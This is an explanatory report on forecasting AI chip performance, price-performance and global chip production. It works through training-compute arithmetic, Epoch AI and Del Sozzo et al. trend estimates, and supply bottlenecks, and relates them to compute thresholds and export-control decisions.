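# Forecasting AI Chips and Computing Power for AI Governance

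## What is being forecast and which decisions depend on it

Forecasts of AI computing power estimate how much computation AI developers will be able to do in the coming years. Analysts make these forecasts by extending trends in chip speed, chip prices, factory output and company spending. Governments and their advisers use them to decide which AI models to regulate, which chips companies may sell abroad, and how many of those chips other countries may buy.

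AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors that do thousands of the multiplications and additions used in AI at once. The main examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). GPUs were originally made for drawing computer graphics, but researchers began to train AI systems on them around 2010 to 2012. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) dates the present era of AI from that change. Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, because the developer runs large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions.

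### FLOP and FLOP/s

The unit for counting this arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step such as multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. People mix up the two units, but FLOP measures an amount and FLOP/s measures a rate, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so one A100 running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

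Regulators have used both units. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and on computing clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second. A company could own a reportable cluster without ever training a reportable model on it.

### From chips or money to training compute

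Every forecast of training compute rests on one of two multiplications. The hardware identity starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. Take a cluster of 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as their standard of comparison. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the H100's peak near 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. Let utilisation be 40%, the value that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also assumes, and let the run last 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

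10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and hardware. That is about 16 times as much as in the example, and on the same assumptions it would need about 160,000 H100s for the 90 days.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four factors to know from outside. Chips spend much of their time waiting because memory delivers data too slowly or one step cannot start until another has finished. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models, which puts the example cluster's total between 1.6 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. *EngGPT2* (2026), a developer's account of its own language model, reports 21% in the main training phase but only 14% in a later one and 8% in another, both below that range. The developer multiplied an A100's peak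 speed by each of these figures to work out where its model stood under the EU AI Act. An analyst who guesses the wrong number format can also get peak speed wrong by about a factor of two, because chips typically run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

The result can be checked without knowing anything about the hardware. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, a language model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP this way, and a more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. Meta used 16,384 H100s, so at 40% utilisation the hardware identity implies a run of about 67 days, which fits the two to four months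 that Erben and colleagues report for leading models. Across 23 models for which developers had published enough detail, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. European Commission guidelines of July 2025 accept either method, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

The spending identity starts from money:

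training compute = money spent × operations bought per dollar

Suppose, for illustration, that an H100 costs $2 an hour. At 40% utilisation, it performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in that hour, so a dollar buys 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 90-day run takes 21.6 million chip-hours and costs $43 million. Multiplying that cost by the FLOP per dollar gives 3 × 10^25 FLOP again. Analysts more often publish price-performance as FLOP/s per dollar of purchase price. To convert this to operations per dollar, they have to assume how long the owner will use the chip and at what utilisation, so two analysts can agree on a chip's speed and price and still disagree about how much computing a budget will buy.

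A forecaster who starts with company budgets can use the spending identity, and one who starts with factory output can use the hardware identity. A sound forecast has to satisfy both, because developers cannot buy more chips than factories make, even if they have the money.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Training compute grows so fast that analysts talk about it in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^27 FLOP is two orders of magnitude above 10^25. A quantity that grows by a factor g each year gains log10(g) orders of magnitude a year, and its doubling time in years is

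doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln g

For g = 5 this is 0.693 ÷ 1.609 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the following rates, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 1.4 years |
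| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | 2.5 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 5.8 years |

Forecasts of training compute depend mostly on how much companies will be willing to spend. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training rises 3.5× a year. Under the spending identity, combining this with 1.49× more performance per dollar gives growth of 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2× a year, close to the 5× in the table. Orders of magnitude add when quantities multiply, so the total is 0.54 + 0.17 = 0.71, with spending accounting for about three quarters of the growth and better-value chips for the rest. This is a rough check, since the rates cover different periods. But Sastry and colleagues found much the same split in 2024 with older data, in which training compute was doubling about every six months and price-performance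 only every two to two and a half years.

Small errors in a growth rate compound. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth in training compute runs from 4× to 6× a year. The two ends differ by a factor of 1.5 after one year and by a factor of about 7.6 after five years, when total growth would be 1,024× at the low end and 7,776× at the high end.

The chip-sales row in the table shows a flow, which is the computing capacity that makers sell in each period. The stock is all the AI computing capacity in existence. To add up different chips in either measure, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, which express a chip's rated speed as a multiple of one H100's. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPUs it supplies to Google, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* counts as 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 each. Training compute has been growing about twice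 as fast as the capacity sold. Unless runs get longer or use their chips more efficiently, this cannot continue indefinitely, because the largest run would need double the share of new chips each year.

### Why policymakers look at compute

Part of Sastry and colleagues' general case for governing compute is that it affects what a model can do. Researchers have found that as developers add training compute, a language model's error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve called a power law. These patterns are known as scaling laws. Lower error tends to bring wider abilities, although scaling laws predict performance on any particular task much less reliably than they predict the error itself.

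The other part is practical. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so even the 10,000-chip cluster in the example needs an industrial power supply. A chip is a physical object that only one user can occupy at a time, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm or dataset at almost no cost. An inspector can also count chips and add up their speed from published specifications. Finally, chips come from very few companies. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Taiwan's TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. Google's TPU volumes suggest that chip design is now less concentrated in one company, but that alone does not ease the bottleneck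 in manufacturing.

Heim and Koessler note that training compute is useful for laws about models because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Using more compute also costs more, so a rule based on compute falls mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that compute became the standard measure because it was easy to quantify and to write into rules, and that policy came to define the "frontier" by inputs instead of by effects in actual use. Supporters of compute thresholds concede much of this. Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They want regulators to use it only as a first filter, and to decide what a developer must do by testing the model itself. Erben and colleagues add that the link between compute and capability has weakened.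 The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after the main training stage, and got a disproportionately large improvement in reasoning. The objection is therefore strong against rules that infer danger directly from a FLOP count, but much weaker against rules that use the count to choose which models to examine, because effects in actual use are observed too late to guide that choice.

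### Three decisions that need a forecast

To decide where to set a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a law treats a model differently, lawmakers need to forecast how many models will exceed it while the law is in force. If they underestimate, the regulator will have more models than its staff can assess, and small developers will carry duties meant for the largest. If they set the threshold too high, risky models will escape scrutiny. The EU AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and Erben and colleagues' projections of how many models would exceed it, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. Model providers also have to forecast, because they must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose starting the two weeks when the provider commits its chips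 to the run, shortly before training begins.

**Where to set a chip limit.** A chip limit is a level of chip performance above which an exporter needs a licence or cannot get one. US rules express it mainly in Total Processing Performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Regulators have to forecast how fast the best chips will improve, because a fixed limit leaves restricted buyers further behind with each new generation. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) studies the performance gaps that such limits might create. If the limit is too loose, a rival can buy the chips it needs to train leading models. If it is too tight or comes too early, exporters lose sales and the rival has more reason to build its own chip industry. Sastry and colleagues report the worry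 that the US controls of October 2022 gave China this incentive, along with the reply that China had been working towards independence long before them. Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls, so the size of their effect is a matter of judgement.

An authority deciding how many AI chips to let a country buy needs a forecast of that country's computing power with and without the sale. Allowing too many chips may help a rival catch up, while allowing too few gives up revenue and leaves the market to the rival's own chipmakers. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on the computing power most countries could buy (The Japan Times, *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips*, 2025), but the government never enforced them. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*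 (2026) made case-by-case approval possible for sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. The rule's text in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50% of the quantity that goes to US customers, so the permitted number depends on a forecast of American demand.

Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, estimated that the rule would allow about two million such chips, as much computing power as a typical leading US AI company owned at the time, according to The News International's *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*. Deliveries stayed far below that ceiling. Beijing restricted imports, and by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping while around 600,000 H200s waited in Hong Kong, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. A forecast of what the seller's government will permit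 predicts deliveries poorly when the buyer's government can also restrict them.

Chinese companies use chips in China and also rent computing power from data centres abroad. A US rule of November 2026 requires licences for chips going to data centres that provide such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026), equivalent to about 750 H100s.

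## Measuring how fast chips improve for their price

The spending identity requires knowing how much computing a dollar buys, and a forecast also requires knowing how fast that amount grows. The main estimates of this growth since 2022 range from about 26% to 49% a year. Most of the spread comes from how analysts choose which chips to count, how to state their speed and which prices to use before they fit a trend.

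### Fitting the line

To make a trend, an analyst lists chips with their release dates, picks a number format in which to state their speed, finds a price for each and divides speed by price. The results climb along a curve that gets steeper every year. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line, which is easier to fit. Del Sozzo et al. use the standard model:

Y = α × e^(βt), or equivalently ln Y = ln α + βt

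Here Y is the quantity that grows (speed per dollar, in this case), t is time in years, α is the starting level and β is the slope. The regression line is the one with the smallest total squared distance from the points. Yearly growth is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 for about 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price. That is about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, β is ln 37 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.40, so performance per dollar grows 49% a year and doubles every 1.7 years.

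Different methods can give substantially different growth rates from the same data. In Epoch AI's series for 2023 to 2025, average performance per dollar rises 2.5-fold between the first quarter and the last. Joining those two points gives growth of 40% a year, while a regression through all 12 quarters gives 49%. The regression is the better method because it relies less on the first and last quarters.

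### The main estimates

Epoch AI's 2022 study lists earlier estimates in which a tenfold improvement in performance per dollar took from 5 to 15 years. The study merged two existing datasets into one of 470 GPUs, including gaming cards, that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. Epoch AI concluded that a doubling time below two years was implausible given the data, but it now estimates 1.7 years.

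The table compares that study with the two recent ones. If a study gives only a growth rate or only a doubling time, the other figure is calculated from the one given.

| Study | Chips | Measure of speed | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs of all kinds | 32-bit | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit | 40% | 2.07 years |
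| Epoch AI, 2022 | 57 GPUs, each the best value in its month | 32-bit | 26% | 2.95 years |
| Del Sozzo et al. | 68 Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo et al. | The same 68 | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | TPP | 49% | 1.7 years |

Del Sozzo et al. collected 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs and found prices for 68 of them. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years in 32-bit. Speed per dollar grew much more slowly because release prices rose 14.8% a year. Dividing the yearly growth factor for 16-bit speed, 1.623, by the factor for price, 1.148, gives 1.41, which matches the 41% in the table. A forecaster who mistakes the trend in chip speed for the trend in speed per dollar will therefore overestimate how much computing power a budget can buy.

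Epoch AI's 2026 analysis doesn't treat chips as points on a graph at all. For each quarter it adds up the performance of every chip sold and divides by everything buyers paid:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP of chip × units sold) ÷ Σ (price of chip × units sold)

A chip that sold widely therefore counts for much more than one that sold poorly. This suits a forecast of what the industry's spending will buy, though it includes some chips that have been sold but are not yet running.

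### Why the estimates differ

The studies agree closely about 32-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that speed per dollar grows by 33% a year, and Del Sozzo et al. put it at 31%, although one sample includes many gaming cards and the other has none. A third estimate, by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, is that the price of a unit of speed falls by about 24% a year, which means the same money buys about 32% more speed. This matches the other two estimates closely, although Del Sozzo et al. cite it as a contrast to their own work.

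The estimates diverge when they include 16-bit speed. Nvidia's datacentre GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo et al. use 32-bit speed for older chips in their 16-bit trend. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit roughly doubles speed, which adds about 4% a year when spread over 18 years. From 2017 Nvidia also added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Together the two changes raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

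Analysts disagree about whether a trend should include that jump. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, against Del Sozzo et al.'s 62%. Rahman, writing for Epoch AI, covers chips from many makers and tracks Tensor Cores separately from ordinary cores. Del Sozzo et al. object that including so many makers gives rarely used chips too much weight. They also argue that analysts should count the two kinds of core together because both take up space on the same silicon. Their approach describes the past better, since customers did get the extra speed, but it could overstate future growth because it spreads a one-time gain over the whole period and then projects it forward.

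Performance per dollar improves more slowly for the best chips than for chips overall. In Epoch AI's 2022 study, it doubled every 2.95 years for the best-value GPUs and every 2.46 years for all GPUs in the sample. Del Sozzo et al. define the best chip as the fastest of each year, and found that performance per dollar for these chips grew two to three percentage points a year more slowly than for the full set. The fastest chips' prices rose 22.7% a year, so buyers paid a growing premium for them. The GPUs used in machine learning seem to be an exception, with a doubling time of 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had moved to better GPUs over time. This group also contained only 26 chips, and its difference from the full sample was not statistically significant.

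Prices are the weakest part of the data. Nvidia usually publishes no official price for its top datacentre chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals, which is why Del Sozzo et al. had to drop a third of their GPUs. Epoch AI uses news coverage and archives of old prices to fill the gaps in its hardware database. Its 2026 analysis tries to estimate what buyers actually paid. Its estimates for the H100 are $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The analysis also corrects for inflation, which Del Sozzo et al. do not. Without that correction, Epoch AI's 49% would fall to 45%, closing nearly half of the gap between the two recent studies.

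The result also depends on whose price is used. Nvidia sells its chips at a high margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners as the price. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e delivered 5.9 times as much performance per dollar in late 2025 as an H100 at its 2025 price, while Nvidia's GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much. Nvidia would have to cut the GB300's price by about 60% to match the TPU. Nvidia's margin may account for much of that difference, and outside customers who rent TPUs from Google also pay a margin. Google and Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to other companies, so analysts should soon have market prices for them.

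Policy can also move the average. Nvidia designed its H20 mainly to comply with US export rules, and the chip delivers about a third of an H100's performance per dollar. It made up about 11% of the spending in Epoch AI's data in the first quarter of 2025, and leaving it out raises that quarter's average by about 9%. By the end of the year, H20 sales had disappeared from the data, which explains part of the apparent improvement in chips over 2025.

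### Growth in steps

Performance per dollar grew unevenly, and in almost no year was its growth close to 49%. It grew at only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the GB200 and GB300. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's figures for spending on each chip, shows the switch.

| Quarter | Blackwell's share of spending | Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
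|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 79% | 2.32 |

Some of this shape comes from the method. Epoch AI keeps one price for every chip except the H100 and H200, so it misses later price cuts on other models, and almost all the measured improvement comes from new chips. But the jump in 2025 is too large for the method alone to explain. Chips bought that year delivered 91% more computing power per dollar than those bought in 2024, compared with a gain of only 23% from 2023 to 2024.

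An analyst who extended the 6% trend in mid-2024 would have forecast a 1.3-fold gain over five years. Extending the later rate of doubling every year gives a 32-fold gain. Epoch AI's 90% interval, 36% to 66% a year, probably understates the uncertainty because it comes from resampling 12 quarters that contain only one big change of chip generation.

The choice of trend matters a great deal over five years:

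- With a doubling time of 2.46 years there are 5 ÷ 2.46 = 2.03 doublings, so a dollar buys 2^2.03 ≈ 4.1 times as much.
- With a doubling time of 1.7 years there are 2.94 doublings, and a dollar buys about 7.7 times as much.

If rental prices fell at the same rate as chip prices, the 90-day training run that cost $43 million in the earlier example would cost about $10.5 million in the first case and $5.6 million in the second. More developers could then afford a run above a fixed legal threshold. Epoch AI's current interval is 4.7 to 12.6 times, so its 2022 estimate falls below that range.

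Del Sozzo et al.'s estimate of 41% a year seems the safer choice for a single central figure, because their 18 years of data cover many chip generations. At that rate, performance for the price would be 5.5 times as high after five years.

### Huang's law

Much faster rates are known as Huang's law, after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In an early version, GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, or double every 1.08 years. In 2022, Epoch AI compared this rate with its data on 470 GPUs and found it strongly overstated. Huang's 2024 version was faster still, at 138% a year. He claimed a thousandfold gain in eight years, from the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion operations per second, to the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion.

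Del Sozzo et al. point out that this trend rests on five chips or chip families and mixes number formats. The P100's figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200's is for 4-bit numbers. The B200's figure also assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles peak speed when at least two of every four numbers are zero. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about four, and sparsity for another factor of two. Dividing these out leaves a gain of about 130 times, or 84% a year, and part of that came from Tensor Cores, which the P100 lacked. Huang's law also covers only speed and doesn't account for price.

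TPP removes most of the format problem, because a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP in both formats. But Nvidia's B300, which belongs to the same generation as the GB300, runs about 3.1 times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones, so its TPP is about 55% higher when calculated from the 4-bit speed. US rules use whichever format gives the highest TPP. The extra 4-bit speed probably accounts for some of the GB300's lead in Epoch AI's price-performance figures, and a developer whose training run needs longer numbers will not get that part of the lead.

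### Peak speed and actual work

All of these trends use the peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Nvidia calculates it at a boosted clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. Chips also lose time waiting for data from memory, which has improved much more slowly than arithmetic.

Del Sozzo et al. find that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, grew 22.6% a year, doubling every 3.4 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* earlier found a doubling time of 4.1 years. Arithmetic speed has grown faster than bandwidth, and engineers call this widening gap the memory wall. Nvidia's C870 of 2007 had to perform about 4.5 operations on each byte it read from memory to keep its arithmetic units busy. The fastest recent chips in Del Sozzo et al.'s data perform 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read at most 7,700 gigabytes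 a second, so they must perform about 290 operations per byte.

Training on large batches of data can often supply that much arithmetic. Inference, which means running a finished model, often cannot, because the chip has to reread the model's parameters and the stored conversation for every new token. Bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year in the same data. At that rate, five years of progress would make a task limited only by bandwidth about 1.5 times cheaper to run, not 5.5 times.

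Recent chips have nevertheless improved faster at inference than their peak speed suggests. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once while a model carries out long tasks as an agent. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process. On this measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s, although its peak 8-bit speed is only a little more than twice that of one H200.

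The difference is large when added up over all chips sold to date. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth, from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, with a rise of only 2.6 times in 8-bit computing power. By the end of that period, Blackwell chips made up about 73% of inference capacity but only half of peak computing power, according to the Russian report.

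The index is itself a model, and it ignores how mature a chip's software is. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a Chinese large language model, a GB300 achieved about half of the predicted throughput. This error would matter less for estimating growth rates if it were similar for every chip, but one test is not enough to establish that.

Measured throughput also depends on how fast a system serves each user. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, ran the language model GLM 5.3 on two systems built from Blackwell chips, the B200 and the GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips in one rack. When each user received 192 tokens a second, the rack system produced 27% more per chip than the B200. At 247 tokens a second, its lead fell to 5% and its output per chip fell by almost half.

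This helps to explain some manufacturers' claims. NVIDIA advertises up to 30 times more throughput per megawatt for Vera Rubin, its next generation, than for the GB300, but only for one model at 160 tokens a second per user. Almost any ratio is possible when systems are compared near the highest speed the older one can reach. Epoch AI's index gives Vera Rubin's VR200 about 2.2 times the inference capacity of a GB300 per chip. The two figures measure different things, but the second is a much better guide to the capacity of a whole fleet doing varied work.

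Peak speed overstates progress for tasks limited by memory, and it understated how much the move to Blackwell improved long-context inference. It remains the right starting point for forecasts of training compute, where adjusting for utilisation accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data. For forecasts of how many AI agents a country or company could run, it can be wrong by a factor of two within a year.

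### Physical limits

The best-known projection of an end to GPU progress is Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022). They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all of the improvement. Because transistors cannot shrink much below the scale of single atoms, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu projected that progress would stop between about 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, unless a new technology replaced today's transistors.

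The fastest chip in Del Sozzo et al.'s data has a 32-bit peak of 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s, just above the top of that range. The comparison is loose because the chip reaches this speed by using Tensor Cores with a shortened 32-bit format and by joining two pieces of silicon in one package. Still, it shows how designers can keep making products faster when transistors improve slowly, though how long they can do so depends on how much further each method can be taken.

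The gains from shorter number formats have the clearest limit. Chips have gone from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit, and only two more halvings would reach a single bit. Accuracy suffers well before that, and the software that converts models to short formats adds extra work.

Joining several pieces of silicon into one chip has a less definite limit. Nvidia's Blackwell chips combine two pieces because a single piece is already close to the largest area that lithography machines can print. But the buyer also pays for the extra silicon. Smaller pieces have fewer defects, which saves some money, but joining pieces improves speed per chip much more than speed per dollar.

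Nvidia has also freed chip space by removing units for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI does not. The B300 has so few of these units left that removing more would free little space.

Power use has also grown, from 171 watts for the C870 to 1,100 watts for the B300. This has limited progress less than one might expect, because 16-bit speed per watt in the fastest chips still rose about 55% a year.

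Although Nvidia has announced much faster chips, Del Sozzo et al. doubt that the trends will continue at their past rates, because so many of the gains came from short-term measures of this kind. They note that Intel's desktop processors improved slightly faster in the late 1990s than GPUs have recently. Progress in ordinary processors has since slowed. They also warn that the current shortage of memory chips could raise prices and widen the gap between arithmetic and memory.

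The case for expecting further improvement is that people have had reason to doubt each of these trends before, but designers kept finding new ways to sustain them. In 2022, a doubling time of 2.5 years looked right, but chips improved faster over the next three years. This record is a fair reason not to forecast a sudden stop in 2027. It is weaker support for forecasting 49% a year over a decade, since nobody can name the techniques that would deliver it.

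Prices could also fall without any progress in engineering. If competition forced Nvidia to match the performance per dollar that Epoch AI calculates for the TPU v6e, buyers of the GB300 would get about 2.5 times as much performance for their money. This gain could happen only once, and it equals a little over two years of growth at the recent rate.

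## Forecasting how many AI chips the world can make

The hardware identity starts from the number of chips, which some analysts forecast from the supply chain. They estimate how much each stage of manufacturing can produce, find the stage that limits total output, and project how fast that stage will expand.

### From wafer to running chip

An AI chip's processor starts as part of a wafer, a 12-inch disc of silicon. TSMC prints the circuits on it, and each wafer yields dozens of working pieces, called dies. TSMC makes the leading AI processors on its most advanced production lines, known as 3 nm and 5 nm, which also make chips for smartphones and PCs.

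Three other companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They stack and connect memory chips so that a processor can read data from them very quickly. TSMC then mounts the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes that TSMC finishes a processor's wafer about ten weeks before the complete chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. The buyer still has to install the chip in a data centre with enough power and cooling. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks.

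### Finding the stage that limits output

Every chip needs a processor, a place on the packaging line and a set of memory stacks, so the scarcest of the three sets the total:

chips made = the smallest of
- wafers × working chips per wafer
- packaging wafers × working modules per packaging wafer
- HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip

Suppose the whole industry had made only Nvidia's B300 in 2025. Each B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. The supply figures in the table are Epoch AI's estimates. The HBM price is the middle of its usual range of $10 to $20 per gigabyte, and the yields per wafer are round numbers chosen for the example.

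| Stage | World supply in 2025 | Assumed use | B300s possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers from 5 nm lines | 2.4 million | 25 chips per wafer | 60 million |
| Packaging | 600,000 wafers | 15 chips per wafer | 9 million |
| HBM | $35 billion | $4,320 per chip | 8 million |

Memory gives the lowest ceiling here, so more packaging capacity alone would not have produced more chips. But the memory ceiling could be anywhere from 6 to 12 million chips for HBM prices within the usual range, so we can't tell from this example whether memory or packaging was scarcer, only that wafers were not the limit.

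Real output is a mix of many chips, so Epoch AI takes the sales of each model, works out how much of each component those chips used, and compares the total with world supply. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values for yields, prices and delays. In March 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the four largest US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) had used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. To double their output that year, they would have needed about 24% of the wafers, which they could have got by outbidding phone makers. But they would also have needed more than 180% of the packaging and memory, which the world could not have supplied at any price.

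The stage of production that most limits chip output can change within a year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS packaging lines, the four designers' share of packaging fell to about 80–85%, and memory became the tighter limit.

A low share doesn't always mean there is supply to spare. About 38% of HBM did not go to the four designers in the last quarter of 2024, but some of it may have gone to Chinese companies, which were reportedly stockpiling HBM ahead of new US export controls. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* warns that the unassigned part of supply can include stockpiles, idle capacity, purchases by other companies and errors in the model. Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones.

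### The AI 2027 forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. The forecast multiplies two growth rates:

growth in computing power = growth in speed per area of silicon × growth in silicon area produced

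1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.25 times a year

Growth of 2.25 times a year over the forecast's 2.75 years gives a factor of 9.3, which Dean rounds to ten.

**Chip efficiency.** The growth rate of 1.35 times a year is a historical trend from Epoch AI, which Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. Dean expected the Rubin R200, the leading chip about three years after the H100, to be six times as fast with about 2.4 times as much silicon. Each unit of area would do 6 ÷ 2.4 = 2.5 times as much work, which matches three years of growth at 1.35. Dean measures speed per area because a bigger chip uses more of the factories' output, so counting its extra size as progress would count that silicon twice. Because this rate is per unit of area, it isn't comparable with the growth in performance per dollar.

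**Chip output.** Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit output through 2027. TSMC had expanded packaging about 2.5 times from 2023 to 2024 and planned growth of 1.6 times a year through 2026. Dean thought it would beat that plan and reach about 2 times a year. But newer chips are harder to package, so more of them fail and TSMC has to refit its lines. Dean divided the growth rate by 1.2 to allow for this:

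2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67, which Dean puts at 1.65

The calculation for HBM works the same way. Production had grown 2.5 times in 2024, SK Hynix projected that demand would grow 1.6 times a year, and Dean assumed growth of 2 times a year. Manufacturers were moving from stacks of 8 memory chips to stacks of 12 and 16, which are harder to make, so Dean again divided by 1.2. Since the result is 1.65 for both stages, the forecast doesn't depend on which one is scarcer.

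The main rows of the forecast are below, with some rounding by Dean.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per area of silicon (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Silicon produced, in millions of H100-sized chips | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Computing power produced, in millions of H100-equivalents | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year's end, in millions of H100-equivalents | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

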